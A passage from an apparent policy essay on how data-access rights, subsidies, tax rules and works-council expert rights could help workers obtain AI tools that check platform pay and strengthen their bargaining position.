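Breaches should be easier to prove in Colorado than in Amsterdam, where judges had to decide whether an explanation was good enough. A Colorado driver who can't see the fare can take a screenshot. Checking whether the fare is accurate is harder, because drivers would still need to compare it with some passengers' receipts.

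A company that has to disclose information may not do it properly. In California, Rideshare Drivers United, which represents more than 20,000 drivers, has sued Uber under Proposition 22, the 2020 ballot measure that lets platforms treat drivers as independent contractors if the platforms meet certain conditions. The group says Uber withholds the earnings information drivers need to check whether they are getting the pay the measure promises, according to JURIST's *California ride-share driver group sues Uber*. It wants the court to rule that Uber can no longer rely on Proposition 22. Losing that protection could cost Uber far more than €4,000 a day, so the threat may be more persuasive. The case has no trial date.

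American companies have also challenged local laws. A federal court has blocked a city ordinance that would stop Uber and Lyft from removing drivers without formal notice or an investigation. Unions and workers' advocates have asked the Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York and two neighbouring states, to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*. A developer who built a tool around such a law would risk a judge suspending the law.

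### Old files and live data

Even a perfect reply to an access request would be too slow for some tools. The table compares the data that different jobs need with the month a platform normally has to reply under the GDPR.

| What the tool does | What it needs | Is a month soon enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Compares offers | Pay, distance and time for each offer | No, drivers have about 15 seconds |
| Checks the platform's cut | Fare and pay for past trips | Yes |
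| Contests a deactivation | Trip history and the reasons for the decision | Often not: Colorado allows 30 days to appeal |
| Tests a proposed pay formula | Past jobs from many workers | Usually |
| Helps workers organise | A way to reach colleagues | Trip records don't provide this |

A daily feed would make more of these jobs possible and save workers from repeating their requests. But it would also be more dangerous if misused, because a feed of current fares could help rival platforms watch each other's prices and avoid competing. Delaying the data by a day or a week would reduce that risk, and most pay tools would work just as well.

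Collective access would be more useful than a daily feed for detecting unfair treatment or negotiating. Suppose a platform pays new drivers £12 for a trip and experienced drivers £10. An experienced driver's file will show only £10 trips, so somebody has to combine files from both groups to see the difference. If every driver has to sign a form and wait, those who take part may also be unrepresentative, as the Oxford and Oxera samples probably are.

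A union could avoid that problem if the law gave it anonymised records for the whole workforce. But some workers may not want a union to have their records, even without their names. As a compromise, a regulator could hold the complete dataset and let unions and researchers analyse it without taking copies. Workers would depend on the regulator, but they wouldn't have to recruit thousands of volunteers to answer a simple question.

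### Privacy, secrets and cost

Trip records can expose passengers as well as drivers. A regular morning pick-up may reveal where someone lives, and a trip to a clinic may reveal something about their health. A take-rate calculator can avoid this risk because it needs only the fare and the driver's pay. A tool that checks whether Uber measured a trip correctly needs the route, so it requires stricter privacy protection. Courts can protect passengers and still give drivers access, as when a court required Ola to give drivers their passenger ratings in anonymised form.

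Asking for data can also bring a driver to the platform's attention. Worker Info Exchange International tells drivers it will use only anonymised or grouped information in court, but if they also want it to make an access request, it has to tell Uber who they are. It says punishing a driver for taking part would be unlawful, though that may not be very reassuring to drivers who fear losing their income.

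Trade secrets are a reasonable concern when the secret helps catch fraud. If drivers knew that software flagged any detour of more than 20%, a dishonest one could add 19% to every trip. The Amsterdam judges' compromise, a list of factors and their rough weights, reveals much less. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person requesting it should see.

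The argument is much weaker for fares. The passenger knows what she paid and the driver knows what he received, so combining the two numbers doesn't reveal how the algorithm works. Uber might still not want competitors to know its margins, but Colorado requires it to show them to drivers anyway.

The cost of compliance depends a lot on how a company answers data requests. If 100,000 drivers each made one request a year, and staff spent an hour on each at a cost of £30, the platform would spend £3 million. A download button that cost £500,000 a year would work out at £5 a driver, and drivers could use it as often as they liked. A café with 20 employees can't spread the cost over so many people, so a duty to provide standard files makes more sense for large platforms, or for the companies that sell scheduling software to cafés.

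### Have stronger rights produced more tools?

Most of the worker data tools with published results come from the United States, which has no federal equivalent of the GDPR. Their builders got data from sources such as screenshots and a payroll-data company. California's privacy law has given workers and contractors a right of access since 2023, but none of these tools relied on it. GigU comes from Brazil, whose data protection law resembles the GDPR, but the app reads the driver's screen.

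This comparison is rough. The United States is a large market with wealthy foundations and many university researchers, and its tools may get more attention in English. Europe might have had even fewer tools without the GDPR. Still, if access rights were enough, at least one European pay checker should have become widely used within eight years. Instead, the best-known results are a research paper, several court rulings and a lawsuit.

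Counting tools can also mislead, because a good enough data right makes some of them unnecessary. British drivers didn't need an app to calculate Uber's cut when it was always 25%, and Colorado's drivers shouldn't need one now. Developers could then work on harder problems, such as finding out whether a platform gives some drivers worse offers than others.

The directive should allow a better test, because some countries will implement it sooner or more strictly than others. Researchers could count the worker tools in each country before and after, and check whether more appear where platforms have to send complete files directly to a union. They would also need to measure pay and successful appeals, since a new tool doesn't help workers if nobody uses it.

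Even free data wouldn't make most of these tools profitable. The hypothetical tool for 100,000 drivers costs $892,000 a year even with cheap AI-written software. If a reliable data feed saved $300,000 of that, the tool would still cost $592,000, nearly 15 times the $40,000 it earns from subscriptions.

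## Would subsidies and tax changes help?

Even with free data and cheap software, the hypothetical tool for drivers would lose $552,000 a year, so it would need outside funding. A government could pay a developer to build the tool, or it could give workers' organisations money to buy what they need. Germany makes employers pay when a works council needs an expert on AI, though only about one council in six has used this right. Tax changes would do less, because they mainly affect whether firms hire people or buy machines.

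### Nine proposals for pro-worker AI

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine policy directions. They want governments to promote pro-worker AI in health care and education, hire more AI experts, fund research, run competitions, tax labour and software more evenly, enforce competition law, and give workers a voice. They also want them to protect people whose expertise companies use to train AI, and to relax licensing rules, such as those that stop nurses from doing some of doctors' work.

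Protecting expertise and relaxing licences may help some workers, but neither would produce a tool that strengthens them against an employer. Grants, prizes, public purchasing, taxes, competition law and worker voice might produce one, although the economists designed these measures for pro-worker AI.

### Higher productivity, same bargaining power

A subsidy can make workers more productive without reducing their employer's power. The table uses the earlier example of an employer with monopsony power, who pays $20 for an hour's work that produces $25. As before, e measures how readily workers leave when pay falls.

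| Invented example | Value of an hour's work | e | Wage | Employer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new tool | $25.00 | 4 | $20.00 | $5.00 |
| Subsidised AI raises output by 10% | $27.50 | 4 | $22.00 | $5.50 |
| A pay-comparison tool makes it easier to leave | $25.00 | 9 | $22.50 | $2.50 |

The subsidised AI is well worth having, since it raises pay by $2 an hour and the employer gains too. But the employer still keeps 20% of what each worker produces. The comparison tool cuts that share to 10%, and no employer would buy it.

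Some AI that raises output could weaken workers. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that a firm that can watch its staff closely has less need to motivate them by sharing profits. An assistant that guides a cleaner and also films her work might make her more productive while reducing her employer's need to share profits with her. A grant programme whose only test was higher productivity would approve it.

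### How the United States taxes people and software

*Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020) puts the effective US tax rate on labour at 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform.

A gap that wide can make a firm automate work that a person would do more cheaply. If a worker wants to take home $20 an hour and taxes take 28% of what the firm pays, she costs the firm about $27.80 an hour. If a machine does the same work for $25 and bears almost no tax, the firm buys the machine, and society spends $25 on work she would have done for $20.

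In the economists' model, the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital. Moving to them from the rates of the 2010s would raise employment by 4%. The gain in welfare would be much smaller, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption, because people value some of the time they would give up to work.

Brookings' *Does the U.S. Tax Code Favor Automation* (2020) argued for cutting back "bonus depreciation", which lets a firm deduct much of an investment's cost immediately. In 2025 Congress instead made a full immediate deduction permanent for equipment and software. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) estimates how this changed the tax on new corporate investments.

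| Corporate investment | Effective rate before the 2025 law | Effective rate after it |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 10.8% | 3.3% |
| Packaged software | 20.2% | 1.8% |
| Custom software | 13.3% | 1.8% |
| Training a firm's own staff | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Research and development | −28.5% | −47.2% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the 2020 paper because the methods differ, and the 2017 law's deduction had already shrunk from 100% to 40% by 2025. But the rate on software is now clearly very low. It is the same as the rate on training, so firms no longer have a tax reason to prefer one over the other. The tax on wages still makes people expensive compared with software.

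When a company can deduct an investment immediately, the government in effect shares both the cost and the income. A company that spends $1,000 on software saves $210 in tax at the 21% corporate rate, so its own share of the cost is $790. It later keeps 79% of the income after tax, so its percentage return is the same as it would be without the tax.

In *Written Comments for AI Workforce Forum*, Acemoglu (2023) listed three ways to even up the tax rates on labor and capital, which were to lower payroll taxes, reduce deductions for capital, or raise the corporate income tax. The third is less useful now that firms can deduct the whole cost of an investment at once, because a higher corporate rate would increase the deduction's value along with the tax on later income, and the two would roughly cancel out. Cutting payroll taxes would still work, but the government would have to replace the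 revenue.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) reaches a similar result for a tax on profits. Suppose a firm would make $100 by automating a job and $90 by keeping the worker. A 20% profits tax would reduce these profits to $80 and $72, so the firm would still automate. A $15 charge on each automated job would instead reduce the profit from automating to $85, so the firm would keep the worker.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo also consider a special tax on automation. They calculate that if Congress left other taxes alone, the best rate would be about 10% and would raise employment by 1.14%. Firms would then automate a task only if it cut costs by more than 10%. The tax is meant to stop automation that displaces workers for almost no gain, without making useful machines more expensive. But a tax inspector would have to know which machines do work that people could do nearly as cheaply.

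Opponents think higher taxes on machines would hurt the workers those taxes are meant to help. ITIF's *How MIT's Work of the Future Project Gets It Wrong* (2020) argues that they would significantly reduce wage growth. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* adds that a self-checkout machine frees a cashier to do something else productive. Both objections are stronger the more a machine raises output and the faster the cashier finds other work. The stakes may be modest either way, since the Congressional Research Service expects the 2025 deductions for business assets to raise investment by only about 1.4%.

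None of these changes would pay for a worker tool. At best they would help indirectly, by making workers harder to replace. If a driverless trip costs $12, a 10% automation tax would raise that to $13.20, so a driver who wants $13 would keep the work but one who wants $14 would still lose it.

The tax system may even favour the employer's software. The Congressional Research Service's *CRS Model Estimates of Marginal Effective Tax Rates on Investment* (2025) attributes the negative rate on research to a tax credit combined with the immediate deduction. A profitable platform can use the credit if its work on a pricing algorithm qualifies as research. A non-profit that builds a pay checker usually has no tax bill to set the credit against, and a start-up without profits may have to wait to use it. Congress could pay the credit in cash for tools that workers control, which would amount to a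 grant.

### Paying the builder

The US government spent nearly $3 billion a year on AI research between 2022 and 2024, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. One percent of that, about $30 million, would run 33 tools for a year at $892,000 each, assuming cheap software but no free data. But the economists want the money to go to research on how people and AI can work together well, because some combinations perform worse than either alone. That research could greatly improve an electrician's assistant, but it wouldn't help a driver find out how much Uber keeps.

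Grants directly address one cause of under-supply, which is that developers can't charge everyone who benefits. But research grants, like foundation grants, end while the tools still need repairs. Acemoglu has suggested a permanent agency modelled on the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Such an agency could maintain tools as well as fund new ones, if Congress gave it that job.

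A government could offer a prize for the first worker-run app to measure take rates accurately for 10,000 drivers. It would pay only for results and wouldn't have to guess which team would succeed. DARPA, the US military's research agency, used competitions to speed up work on self-driving cars.

But the teams would have to find the money to compete. Suppose four equally good teams each need to spend $500,000, and the prize is $1.5 million. Each can expect to win $375,000, so none should enter for the prize alone. A company might still enter if it could later sell the technology to employers, but a drivers' union probably couldn't enter. Acemoglu and colleagues also doubt that the many publicly funded failures that come with fierce competition would be politically acceptable in the United States.

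Government programmes since 2025 that fund technology for the workers' side are hard to find. HUMAINE, a federally funded research centre in Bochum, Germany, comes close with its *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI* (2026), a model agreement on AI for employers and works councils. It contains suggested wording and advice on how to proceed. Any council can copy it for free, which suits public funding well, but as a document it can't analyse an employer's software.

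### Paying the buyer

Governments can also create demand. A 2009 law rewarded American hospitals for adopting electronic health records and penalised those that didn't. Less than a decade later, the share using them had risen from about 10% to nearly all. Another federal programme, E-Rate, subsidises internet connections for schools and libraries every year. Worker tools lack such steady funding for running costs.

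Public insurance pays for 43% of American health spending, so the government could set conditions for payment, such as requiring home-care agencies to give workers records of their hours and pay in a standard file. That would supply data that tools for workers now lack and create demand for the tools. But the government pays the agencies' bills, which gives it a reason not to help workers claim more from those agencies. A school district would have a similar reason not to buy its teachers software for filing grievances.

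Giving the money to individual workers avoids that conflict, but many may not use it. A $20 voucher for each of the 100,000 drivers would cover the original tool's full $2 million cost if everyone used theirs. If only 2% did, the tool would again earn $40,000. Making the tool free won't necessarily persuade drivers who think signing up is too much trouble. An organisation that can buy the tool for all of them at once solves this problem much better than vouchers do.

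### Germany's right to an AI expert

A German works council can call in an outside expert if it needs one to do its job, and the employer pays. Before 2021, employers could dispute whether a council needed help with AI. The law now treats an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess AI that the employer is introducing or using. The two sides still have to agree on details such as the expert's fee.

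The rule deals with free-riding, because the employer pays on behalf of the whole workforce. It also gives the money to the works council, which can use what it learns because German employers need its agreement for many systems that monitor staff.

Few councils have used the right so far. *Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) found that 24 had done so, or 16% of the surveyed councils at workplaces with AI. A year later the figure was 17%, according to *Zunehmender KI-Einsatz in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026). Both surveys covered workplaces with at least 50 employees in industries likely to use AI, so councils elsewhere probably use the right even less often.

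Over the same year, the share of councils with enough outside advice on AI fell from 47% to 33%. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack don't know why, but suggest that general advice no longer satisfies councils, which now need specialised help with particular systems. This fits their finding that the share of councils using outside advisers to build up their own knowledge of AI rose from 12% to 26%, so demand may have grown faster than supply.

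A legal right also doesn't end disputes over using it. In the 2024 survey, 52% of councils that management did not regularly involve in new technology reported disagreement over when to bring in outside experts. In 2025, 28% of councils said the two sides disagreed about what counts as AI. The automatic right to an expert applies only to AI, so the employer has a financial reason to argue that a scheduling program is ordinary software.

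The number of workplaces with a works agreement specifically on AI rose from 4 to 31 between the surveys. It also rose from 2 to 12 among the 160 workplaces that took part both times, so the change in sample doesn't fully explain the increase. But the experts may not have caused it, because councils had also received more training and more information from management, and AI use had spread. Krzywdzinski and Wotschack don't report whether councils that hired an expert won better terms. A useful next study would compare them with similar councils that didn't hire one.

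Employers' main objection is the cost. Before the law passed, BVAU, an association of company employment lawyers, warned that an unconditional right to AI experts could considerably increase the effort needed to reach agreements. *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), by the textile employers' association Südwesttextil, proposed changing the rule. The cost matters most for small firms. An expert's fee of €15,000, for example, would be €60 per employee at a firm with 250 people and €300 at one with 50.

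The right covers expert advice, and each expert's report normally helps only one workplace. If 100 councils each spent €15,000 on similar questions, their employers would pay €1.5 million, and there might still be no software that the next council could use. Letting councils pool part of the money for a shared testing tool might cost employers less and help more workers.

The United States couldn't easily copy the rule, because it has no works councils and restricts what employers may give unions. The nearest equivalent for drivers is Washington State's fee of 15 cents a trip, which funds an organisation that can choose its own tools.

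### Do the policies match the problem?

Gans calls the nine directions a "laundry list of unobjectionable policies". He argues that encouraging competition or training officials in AI may be sensible, but that neither is obviously connected to a bias that keeps certain kinds of AI off the market.

He is right that the list is too loose. But for countervailing tools, most of the policies correspond to an obstacle that developers face.

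| Policy | Cause of under-supply it addresses | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Developers can't charge everyone who benefits | Money for upkeep |
| Prizes | Employers are more profitable customers | Money to compete |
| Public purchasing | Too few paying customers, and sometimes missing data | Help where the state isn't a buyer |
| Equal taxes on labour and software | None directly; reduces the incentive to automate | A customer for worker tools |
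| Competition law | Platforms can block or buy a tool | A way to cover its costs |
| Worker voice with a budget | Free-riding and the lack of an organised buyer | Help for workers without representatives |

Acemoglu and colleagues would use competition law mainly against dominant AI companies, because start-ups tend to build what those companies might buy. For worker tools, action against labour platforms would be more useful. A competition authority could stop a platform from buying a popular pay checker and closing it, or from blocking it without good reason, as StopClub has asked Brazil's authority to do. That would make investing in these tools safer but wouldn't bring them subscribers.

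Giving workers a say helps only if it comes with money or power. The economists suggest safety rules that limit untested AI and intrusive monitoring. These rules would restrict employers' software, as most union AI clauses do, but would not give workers software of their own.

The table is a partial answer to Gans. Some of these obstacles also hold back tools that only move money from a platform to its drivers, and the case for subsidising those tools rests on fairness.

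### Can officials choose the right tools?

Gans also thinks governments can't predict a technology's effects on workers well enough to pick the good ones. An example from Acemoglu and colleagues supports him. The US patent office helped develop an AI search tool that finds earlier inventions similar to a new application. By June 2024, almost 80% of its examiners had tried at least one of its AI search features. The economists' "tentative answer" is that the tool is pro-worker, but they add that it may just save labour if it only speeds up what examiners already do. An official will struggle to judge a proposed tool from a grant application if three leading economists can't be sure about one that is already in use.

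Officials could judge who controls a tool more easily than how it affects workers' skills. They could check who appoints the board, who can see the data, and whether workers can switch the tool off. Colorado already uses similar tests to keep ride-hailing companies from influencing its driver support organisation. A company could still set up a friendly workers' group to collect the money, so officials would have to check who really ran it. They would also need evidence that the tool worked, since worker control doesn't guarantee that.

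Vendors may benefit more than workers from a badly designed subsidy. Many of the subsidized record systems that American hospitals bought after 2009 couldn't easily exchange data, and in 2016 Congress banned their makers from blocking data exchange. A government that paid for worker tools could require from the start that the code be open and that workers be able to move their records to a competing tool. Paying part of the money only after a year of regular use would also discourage developers from collecting a grant and abandoning the app.

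### Public money for one side of a dispute

Taxpayers might reasonably ask why they should fund a tool that checks Uber drivers' pay, since the grant would deliberately favour one side. One reply is that the companies already get public money through the research credit, but any profitable business can claim that credit if its research qualifies.

Legal aid is a better precedent. Governments that pay for tenants' lawyers fund one side of a private dispute because a court is more likely to decide correctly if it hears both sides properly. The same reasoning supports funding a tool that checks whether a platform paid what it promised or gathers evidence for a deactivated driver's appeal. It doesn't extend to a tool for negotiating a lower take rate, because there is no correct rate for a court to find.

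Legal aid also shows that governments can subsidize either the people who use a service or the organizations that provide it. England has mostly paid private lawyers for the clients they take on, while the US Congress funds non-profit law offices through the Legal Services Corporation. In both countries the lawyer's duty is to the client, even though the state pays. A worker tool would need a similar rule requiring it to serve the worker's interests.

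Governments can easily cut or restrict such support. In 2013 England ended legal aid for most employment cases other than discrimination. Since 1996, Congress has barred the legal aid offices it funds from bringing class actions, even with money from other sources. A legislature that applied the same rule to the worker tools it funds might let a driver use one to appeal her own deactivation, but bar her union from combining her records with those of a thousand other drivers.
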